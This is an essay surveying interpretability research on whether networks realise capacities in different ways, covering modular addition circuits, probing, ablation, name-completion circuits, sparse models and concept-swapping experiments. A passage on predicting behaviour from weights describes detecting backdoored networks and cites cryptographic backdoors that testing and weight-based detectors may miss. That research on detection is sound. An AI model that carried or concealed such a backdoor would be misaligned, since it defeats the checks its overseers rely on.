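This works because all pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The pairs 0 and 1, 2 and 11, and 10 and 3 add up to 1 on a clock, and their midpoints lie at 15°. The midpoint of 5 and 8 lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, like a pizza. Step 3 removes the difference between the two ends of a line and roughly doubles the angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Layers with a ReLU can easily compute absolute values, as in the gate network. Trained networks use a more elaborate version of this step.

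For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which gives α = 0.18 and β = 0.09. The answer 1 scores 0.21, while 0 scores 0.18 and 2 scores 0.17. For 0 and 1, the midpoint is further from the centre, and the answer 1 scores 0.77. In general, the score is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

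That factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still cause errors. Networks reduce these errors by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network with three circles.

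Zhong and colleagues used the two formulas to tell the procedures apart. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two points matters, so a small change to either point should affect a score in the same way. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on the other's position. The average similarity of the two effects was 99% in their example network with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention. They also measured how little the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other, as expected from the extra factor in the Pizza's formula.

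Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched only at higher attention strengths. Some networks may use one procedure on some circles and the other on the rest. The two procedures don't cover every solution. Among the transformers that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 12% or fewer of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers left those that didn't for later study.

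### One algorithm or two

If Zhong and colleagues are right, networks can use different algorithms to add perfectly, so the capacity is multiply realised at the level of algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

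They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from several of its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists.

Units in the trained networks narrow down the answer in a similar way. Each unit's response follows a wave as the input number increases. If the modulus is 66 and the wave repeats 11 times, its height is the same for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. These numbers form a coset. If the modulus is 67, which is prime, each repetition spans slightly more than 6 numbers, but the wave is still near its peak at 0, 6, 12 and 18. Its height is 0.996 at 6, compared with 0.51 at 1. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Waves of different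 frequencies pick out different approximate cosets, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

McCracken and colleagues prove a bound by which five random frequencies are enough, for a modulus of 59, to give a 90% probability that the right answer's score leads every other by at least a tenth of its own value. For a modulus of 3,481, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew with the logarithm of the modulus. When they replaced the units' actual responses with fitted waves, accuracy usually stayed at 100% across many sizes, depths and training settings.

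McCracken and colleagues do not deny that Clock and Pizza circuits differ. They use "abstract algorithm" to mean a template that leaves some steps open. Two programs, for example, can search a graph in the same order but use different data structures to track their place. Even the shape of the waves is partly open. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from cosine waves, square waves or both all reach perfect accuracy as they become wider.

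Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Before the ReLU, a typical first-layer unit computes cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where training sets the phases φ and ψ. If the two phases are equal, this can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

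All units of the same frequency then depend on the input only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. The possible values of these sums form a disc. If the phases are independent, the units instead depend on four separate numbers, whose possible values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found nearly equal phases in hundreds of trained networks, both with constant attention and with ordinary attention. They also found that two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in both a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. A simpler network without attention, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a torus instead of a disc. The torus separates the pair 1 and 7 from the pair 2 and 8, which the disc puts together at its centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nevertheless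 count the disc and the torus as one family, because adding matching coordinates turns the torus into the disc.

However, the two kinds of transformer are not quite the same. They overlap on both of Zhong and colleagues' measures, but the difference on the first is "very strong" by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own statistics. A few units in the networks with ordinary attention also respond to the sum of the two angles, as units in a Clock would. The evidence fits networks that vary along a range, without reaching a pure Clock, better than it fits networks that all use a single procedure.

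Whether modular addition is multiply realised therefore depends on how finely we describe the networks. The networks with constant and ordinary attention tend to differ in how their scores respond to changes. Their first layers have the same shape, which differs from that of the network with the torus. All of the networks fit McCracken and colleagues' template, but no two have the same weights.

The approximate-coset template excludes some methods of adding modulo 59, such as looking up the sum in a table of 3,481 stored answers, or adding the numbers and subtracting 59 if the total is 59 or more. But a network can sort numbers into approximate cosets and still give wrong answers, as the Pizza network does when restricted to one circle. To determine whether a network can add correctly, a description must also include how many frequencies the network uses and how well it combines them.

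Some low-level differences between networks matter only for capacities other than the one being compared. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31, using layers of 256 units. They calculated the effective number of units a network uses as (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the size of a unit's outgoing weights. For example, four units with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as two. With ordinary training, the effective number was 154. It rose to 254 when they made the learning signal equally strong for every unit, yet all their checks indicated the same wave-based algorithm. The increase also appeared on a measure that is unaffected by rescaling a unit.

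Sager and colleagues compared networks that added with similar accuracy, at 99.8% for ordinary training and 97.6% for a modified version, but used different numbers of units. The networks that used more units kept working better after the researchers deleted some at random. Those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by drawing on their spare units. We may thus be able to tell from a description of the algorithm alone that a network can add, but not whether it could still add after losing a hundred units.

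### Equal scores on an incomplete test

A network that answers all 3,481 questions correctly has been tested on every possible input, but tests of language can cover only a sample. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies began with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the random order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

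All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence contains the same words as the first but does not follow from it. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A capacity is relative to stated conditions, and the 100 models shared one only for sentences like those in the standard test. A model can do well on these by checking whether the two sentences have most of their words in common, since this is a good guide in ordinary examples. Using word order to judge what follows from a sentence is a different capacity, which the worst models lacked and the best had only weakly. The models' different results in unusual cases therefore reflect a difference in capacity, not breakdowns in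 some of 100 realisations of the same capacity.

The result is consistent with supervenience, because the finished models had different weights. But it means we must check that two networks have the same capacity before we ask whether they realise it differently. Equal scores are not enough if the test leaves out cases where the networks would behave differently.

### The same picture from different networks

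Networks can also give the same output on every input and still respond differently to changes in their weights. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so its whole task is a fixed grid of points. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network of the same architecture to draw the same picture, using ordinary gradient-based training.

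For one of the pictures, a skull, the two networks produce almost identical images, but their internal units respond to different things. In the Picbreeder network, many units show simple patterns that correspond to the picture's structure, such as its left-right symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call this a unified factored representation. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches that form a skull only when combined at the output, which they call a fractured entangled representation.

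They then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made no visual sense. If the capacity is to draw this skull, both networks have it, but only the Picbreeder network can be made to draw the skull with one eye closed by a small change.

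The comparison involves a few small networks with two very different histories. The Picbreeder skull descended from a long series of other pictures, each of which somebody liked, whereas the other network was trained on the finished skull alone. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models also have fractured representations. If they do, output tests could miss a difference that affects how easily a model can learn something new.

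### Testing for a shared algorithm

Researchers identified the Clock and the Pizza by working out each procedure and then looking for signs of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. It treats two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

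To test whether two networks share an algorithm, Sun and Toneva first make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit for the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Activations count as similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, the network's own variant should be closer only about half the time.

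Each round includes two such comparisons, one from each network's side. If a network's own variant is closer in s of the comparisons made over n rounds, the networks' congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|. For example, ten rounds include twenty comparisons. The congruity is 1 if a network's own variant is closer in ten of them, 0.5 if it is closer in fifteen, and 0 if it is closer in all twenty.

To check the test against known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs as transformers and made 100 variants of each. All six decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

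Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues used. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for it. The average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The high congruity among the Pythia models, which included sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, suggests that researchers could study a small model to learn how a larger one does the task. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

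Congruity scores are hard to compare between experiments. GPT-2's next-word prediction and its identification of parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48, which is higher than the average for two programs that both sort a list. The test also requires finding a circuit in each network before making variants, although it doesn't require naming the algorithm. Because the test compares activations with linear maps, it could miss an algorithm that two networks share but store in non-linearly related forms.

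Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that defining "same algorithm" without one leads to absurd results. Their test therefore still has the dependence on level of abstraction that appeared in modular addition.

### Predicting behaviour from weights

Supervenience alone implies nothing about networks whose weights differ even slightly. If we can predict what an unfamiliar network will do from its weights, we have found a regularity that holds across different networks. Running the network does not count as prediction, since that only computes its outputs one at a time.

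A network's performance can be predicted from its weights, at least for small networks. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Unterthiner and colleagues, who used statistics of trained networks' weights to predict their performance without giving the networks any input. The predictions accounted for at least 98% of the variation in performance.

Networks with the same weight statistics can still differ in capacity. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, took a network that sorted photographs into ten classes with 82% accuracy and shuffled the numbers within each of its arrays. Accuracy fell to 8%, which is worse than guessing. Shuffling doesn't change the average or spread of the numbers in any array, so a method that used only these statistics would predict the same accuracy for both networks.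 Such methods can succeed because training rarely produces networks like the shuffled one.

Kabra and colleagues tried to predict specific behaviour. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights to answer questions about the weights of tiny transformers, such as whether a network has units that are never active. Its training included networks with ten kinds of harmless defect but none with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. They then used the model's answers to rank new networks by how suspicious they looked. The ranking put a backdoored network above a clean one 93% of the time for a standard type of backdoor and 81% of the time for a mixture of types, compared with 50% for guessing.

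Kabra and colleagues designed simpler detectors by hand that did about as well as the language model on the type of backdoor they suited, but one fell below 50% on backdoors with a fainter effect on the weights. The language model stayed between 74% and 89% on all four types, and did worst on a backdoor that largely bypasses attention. Kabra and colleagues accept that it detects statistical signs of backdoors, not the mechanism. To catch 94% of the standard backdoors, it also had to flag 20% of the clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, about 95% of the networks it flagged would be clean.

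In a separate experiment, they trained the same language model to work out a tiny transformer's outputs from its weights. When it had to compute a whole layer at once, its accuracy stopped at 45%, which it could reach by ignoring most of that layer's weights. It reached 99% when it did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code handled the non-linear steps. But starting the backdoor detector from this trained simulator lowered its result on the mixture from 81% to 73%. So working through a network's arithmetic and recognising what kind of network it is seem to be partly separate skills.

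All these transformers had only about 2,000 weights. Ahmed gave networks with about 125,000 weights, written out as plain text, to Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model that had no tools for running them. Claude correctly recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, and noticed that the output weights separate the vehicles from the animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs, which did not affect the network's accuracy. Claude still found the separation, but it named the classes according to their usual order and misidentified all nine pairs it interpreted, for example mistaking trucks for horses. In another network, which classified satellite images with more than 99% accuracy, it identified the output for trees as "frog".

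The weights contained the information it lacked. The reordered network's truck output still responded to photographs of trucks, so a reader could have discovered this by following the computation from the pixels to that output. However, Ahmed ran most tests only once, and 125,000 weights may be too many for any reader to follow without a calculator. Ahmed also describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play, given a prompt that explained what each input stood for. Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models tended to flatter, but it could once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

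Someone can also design a network to defeat such methods. Kabra and colleagues cite work by Draguns and colleagues (2024) on cryptographic backdoors, which no efficient method can activate without the trigger. The weights of such a network still determine how it would respond to the trigger, but testing will not reveal the backdoor, and a detector trained on the weights of networks with ordinary backdoors may miss it.

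## Experiments that alter the inside of a trained network

Two networks trained separately usually differ in almost every weight, so if only one has a capacity, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. Researchers get a cleaner comparison by changing a single part of one trained network and running the same inputs again. The rest of the network stays the same, so any change in its answers must come from that part.

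### Information a network contains and information it uses

Many studies only read a network's activations. A researcher records the activations in one layer for many sentences and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the sentences from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that property, but the network may not use it. For example, in Geiger and colleagues' second circuit for comparing pairs, the variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but no later step uses the result. A probe could read the comparison from D₁ without error, even though deleting D₁ would not change any of the circuit's answers.

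By the early 2020s, researchers had begun to erase information from networks as well as read it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) did so in BERT, using subject-verb agreement in English. BERT received sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" with the main verb hidden, and succeeded if it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To do this reliably, it needs information that "boy" is singular. The plural noun "keys" serves as a distractor.

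The probe was a list of weights θ. Apart from a constant, it gave each word's vector r the score θ·r, which was high for singular words and low for plural ones. To erase what the probe had found, the researchers subtracted the part of r that lies along θ:

r′ = r − (θ·r / θ·θ) θ

Suppose θ = (0.6, 0.8), a singular noun has the vector (2, 1), and a plural noun has the vector (−0.4, −2.2). Their scores, which are their dot products with θ, are 2 and −2. Subtracting each noun's score times θ from its vector leaves (0.8, −0.6) in both cases, so no later layer can distinguish the two nouns. BERT's vectors have 768 components, and one subtraction may leave traces of grammatical number in other directions. Lasri and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what remained, erased its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover grammatical number.

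Erasing the noun's number at the noun's position lowered BERT's accuracy on the verbs. Erasing the directions that a probe had learned from verbs did no harm at that position, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop. Erasing the directions learned from nouns also made little difference at the hidden verb. Lasri and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs.

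They could also follow the information about number through BERT's 12 layers. Erasing it at the noun mattered only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb mattered only after layer 9, so it must have moved from the noun to the verb by then. Accuracy fell by about 10% when they stopped the verb's position from attending directly to the noun, and by up to 40% when they stopped every word from attending to the noun. Much of the information therefore reached the verb through other words in the sentence.

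The drop in accuracy after erasure shows that BERT relied on a linear encoding of number. The absence of a drop would have been weaker evidence that BERT did not use number, because it might still have used number in a non-linear form that the probes could not detect.

### Deleting, replacing and steering

Deletion sets an activation to a fixed value, usually zero or its average over many inputs. This can show that a behaviour depends on a part, but the chosen value may still act as information about the input in the rest of the network. In the gate network, for example, H₁ and H₂ are both zero whenever the first pair of objects matches. If we set them to zero, the network treats every first pair as matching and gets the eight inputs with a differing first pair wrong. If we instead set each to its average over the sixteen inputs, 0.25, the network treats every first pair as differing and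 gets the other eight inputs wrong. Both deletions show that the answers depend on these units, but each fixes the result of the comparison instead of removing it.

Replacement copies the activation from a run on another input, as in the interchange interventions used to test causal abstraction. It can show what information a part carries because it leads to a specific prediction, as it did for H₁ and H₂ in the gate network. The two inputs have to be chosen carefully, because if they also differ in length or topic, the copied activations may carry that difference.

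Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The researchers had found a feature (a direction in the activations that corresponds to some concept) that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. After they amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. For example, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

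Steering shows that activating a direction can change the output in a certain way. The activation may be far stronger than any ordinary input would produce, so we can't infer that the direction has the same effect in normal use.

### A circuit that completes names

Researchers have used deletion and replacement to find whole circuits. A well-known example is how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model got 79.7% of such prompts right.

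Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed the behaviour to 26 attention heads. A head is one of several units in an attention layer, each of which moves its own selection of information between words, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. The 26 heads fall into seven classes, and together they carry out a simple procedure:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
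2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

"S-inhibition" heads suppress the repeated name, and "name-mover" heads copy the other name to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model does when the other heads are disabled, so this tests sufficiency. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, which is checked by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and seeing whether performance suffers equally. It is minimal if every head in it makes a difference, at least when some of the others have been removed. Wang and colleagues report that the results supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

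Completeness and minimality have these roundabout definitions because deleting one head at a time can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name-mover heads, other heads that had contributed little before began to do the same work. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

We can build a backup into the gate network. Take the version without K₃ and K₄, whose output is Y = K₁ + K₂, where K₁ is 1 if only the first pair differs. Now add a later unit that, like the later layers of a transformer, can still read earlier results:

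B = ReLU(H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄ − K₁)

The output becomes Y = K₁ + K₂ + B. As long as K₁ works, it cancels the rest of the sum and B stays at zero. The table shows what happens for the input (0, 1, 1, 1), where the correct answer is 0.

| Units deleted | K₁ | B | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (right) |
| K₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (right) |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (right) |
| K₁ and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

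K₁ produces the answer whenever the network is intact, and the network fails if we delete both K₁ and B. But if we deleted only one unit at a time, we would conclude that the network needs neither.

"The capacity depends on this part" can mean that the part produces the answer in the unaltered network, or that the network would lose the capacity without the part. The first is true of both K₁ and the name movers. The second is false of K₁, and also false of the name movers to the extent that their backups compensate. The capacity still supervenes on the heads and their connections, but a description of its minimal base has to allow for either the name movers or their backups.

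The circuit also explains the model's behavior only on the kind of sentence used to find it. If Mary's name also appears twice, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary felt thirsty, so John gave a drink to", step 2 discards both names and the procedure has nothing to output. If the model still answers "Mary", it must be doing something the three steps leave out.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

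Circuits are hard to find partly because training spreads each computation over many units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by gradually forcing most weights to zero during training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers trained the models to continue Python code and tested them on 20 tasks that each required a choice between two continuations.

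For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task well when every other unit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. They were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, since deleting them from an otherwise intact model severely harmed performance.

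In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has only 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer computes one activation that is positive at any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first activation to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that value selects the matching mark.

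Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It computes the average number of opening brackets per token so far and chooses two if the average exceeds a threshold. This average falls as a list gets longer, so the circuit can wrongly choose one bracket for a long nested list. With 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, but a nested list of 100 tokens averages only 0.02. As Gao and colleagues predicted, the complete model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and it closed flat lists with too many when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. The circuit therefore explained failures on inputs that nobody had used to find it, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than another success on the original task. The failures also show that the model can close nested lists only when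 they are fairly short.

Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. This is some evidence that they average brackets too, although different procedures could fail on the same inputs. To test this more directly, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with linear maps that translate their activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed a sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model also became much more likely to use the other mark.

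With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser made it worse at predicting code. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. The small circuits show that a network can organise a few simple capacities compactly, but larger, ordinary models may be organised far less tidily.

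### Swapping the steps a model does not write

Researchers can also intervene on large commercial models without knowing the full circuit. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A theory of consciousness inspired the title and the experiments, but the paper takes no position on subjective experience, and readers can assess its interventions without relying on the theory.

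The researchers first computed a vector for each word that a model can produce. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. They used the result to find which change in the layer would, on average, make each word more likely at that position or a later one. This change is the word's vector, and the J-space is the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these vectors.

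In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model had to work out that the animal is a spider, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the middle layers, the activations had a strong component along the vector for "spider". The researchers swapped this component with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

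Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to have used the concept before it had the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8" and the model did not use the spider as an intermediate step. The triviality problem of flexible alignment maps is also less serious here, because the researchers did not fit the vectors to these questions.

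They then built a different representation of each intermediate concept by averaging the activations on prompts that implied it, and split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as expected in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. So a small part of a representation can have most of the effect on an answer.

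Another experiment revealed a difference that a probe would have missed. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the vector for "Spanish" in its activations for the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model identified it as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the two kinds of questions almost every time and left the continuations largely unaffected. The "Spanish" vector was active at similar rates whatever the task, so a probe would have found it in every case. Only the intervention showed that naming the language and writing in it depend on different parts of the activations.

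Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. The heaviest version of this deletion reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero but had almost no effect on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics fell less when the model could write out its steps instead of holding them in its activations.

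A failed swap is harder to interpret. Swapping number words worked poorly, which might mean that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or that the method gives the wrong vectors for them. The method also covers only concepts that a single token can express. The results therefore identify only part of what these models use in multi-step answers.

### Correlations and interventions in NeuroCogMap

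In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) cover many more capacities at once. They began with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They grouped features that responded to similar texts into "parcels", a term borrowed from brain mapping, and linked the parcels to 45 capabilities such as verification and ethical reasoning. Their main map divides Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, into 270 parcels.

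Their claims rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Intervention on activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels have the functions that the map assigns to them | Altering a parcel changed outputs in the predicted direction | Yes |
| Parcels support particular capabilities | Suppressing linked parcels lowered the right answer's probability more than suppressing unrelated ones | Yes |
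| Adjusting parcels can correct failures | Steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6% in one test | Yes |
| Failures arise from disruptions of particular systems | Parcels and the links between them differed in activity between good and bad answers | No |
| Parcel activity can reveal failures | A detector ranked a false answer as more suspect than a true one about 84% of the time in the larger Gemma model | No |
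| Parcels correspond to regions of the human brain | Parcel activity predicted brain responses to stories with a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the best alternative | No |
| Harder capabilities build on simpler ones | Models learned two-step reasoning better when their training also included simpler tasks | No, the researchers changed the training data |

The steering result does not prove the claim about what causes failures, because strengthening a parcel might make a model refuse a harmful request even if something other than a weak parcel had led it to comply. The 98.6% score also does not show by itself that the steered model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a model that refused every request would score 100% on a test made up only of harmful ones.

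The brain comparison is less direct evidence about what produces the model's behaviour. Two systems' responses to the same story can be correlated because both systems follow its content, even if they use different procedures to do so. Sun and colleagues accept that the comparison does not imply that models and brains share mechanisms. An intervention would be needed to show that the parcels that best predict brain activity are also the ones a model relies on to follow a story.

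### From a working circuit to understanding

Even if interventions have shown how a circuit produces a behaviour, we can infer that the model understands what it is doing only if we also assume that anything that produces the behaviour in this way has that understanding. No experiment on the circuit can establish this assumption, because it is about what counts as understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz try to supply it. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and propose three tiers of it:

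- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, such as the descriptions and pictures that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes in the world.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a circuit that captures what connects them.

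The tiers make claims about understanding easier to test. For example, a feature that responds only to the bridge's English name would fail at the conceptual tier. The proposal also explains the intuition about Block's machine, which stores every conversation separately, with nothing connecting them.

One could object that the three tiers are too easy to meet. The bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues seems to qualify for the highest tier, since it uses one general rule instead of a list of memorised cases. But the rule is to average the brackets, which fails on long enough lists, and many people would say that the model has found a shortcut and does not understand nesting. If we respond by requiring the circuit to capture the correct principle, we have to say how often it may fail, because people who understand nested brackets also lose count in long lists. The difference may be that a person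 who loses count can usually recognise the mistake and recount, which none of the three tiers requires.

Beckmann and Queloz describe the internal structures as functionally analogous to understanding, but do not claim that models understand as people do. They say that the two differ radically because models use "parallel mechanisms", as when Claude adds two numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. With this qualification, the argument supports the modest conclusion that some models do more than store word statistics. Anyone who thinks that understanding also requires a history of learning, or a suitable relation to the outside world, can accept every experimental result and still deny that the model understands.

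The evidence for the conceptual tier also depends on the method used to find features. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a debate about whether sparse autoencoders find features that a model uses. Some features found this way fail to generalise beyond the data used to find them, and others may be statistical artefacts. Intervening on a feature can show that it has an effect, but not that its description is correct for every input.

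The claim that a network understands something also covers more cases than anyone has tested. An intervention shows that one network's answers depend on a certain part of it for the inputs tried. GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to complete names, so the capacity does not require the name-mover heads. Even within GPT-2 small, disabling those heads for sentences about two names does not show which heads the model would use for sentences about three.

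## Observations of capacities appearing during training and with size

Researchers usually intervene on a finished network, but to learn how it came to have a capacity, they compare it with earlier versions of itself or with smaller models of the same family. People often call a capacity "emergent" if it appears late in such a series, which can make it sound like something beyond the network's arithmetic.

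The claim that language models have emergent abilities goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

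"Emergent" can mean at least three things here:

- Developers did not train the model for the capacity directly.
- The capacity appeared abruptly.
- Nobody could derive the capacity from lower-level facts.

Wei and colleagues make the first two claims. They point out that developers did not explicitly include these tasks in training, and that extending the curve of smaller models' scores would not have predicted the jumps. Neither claim implies the third, because extending the curve uses other models' scores, whereas supervenience concerns the model's own weights.

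Whether anyone trained a model for a capacity is a fact about the model's history. Millière and Buckner note that people can often trace a surprising capacity back to the training data afterwards. For example, a model trained on thousands of chess games can be expected to produce plausible moves. A copy of the model created by chance would produce the same moves without that history, so the emergence of a capacity nobody trained for is no evidence about its supervenience base.

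### Weak and strong emergence

Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls a property of a whole weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale facts, but only by a complicated derivation. In the stronger version, which he prefers, the only way to derive the property is to simulate the system step by step. He calls a property "resultant" if it can be derived simply. For example, no single point has a shape, but if all the points of a figure are equally far from a given point, we can conclude at once that they form a circle.

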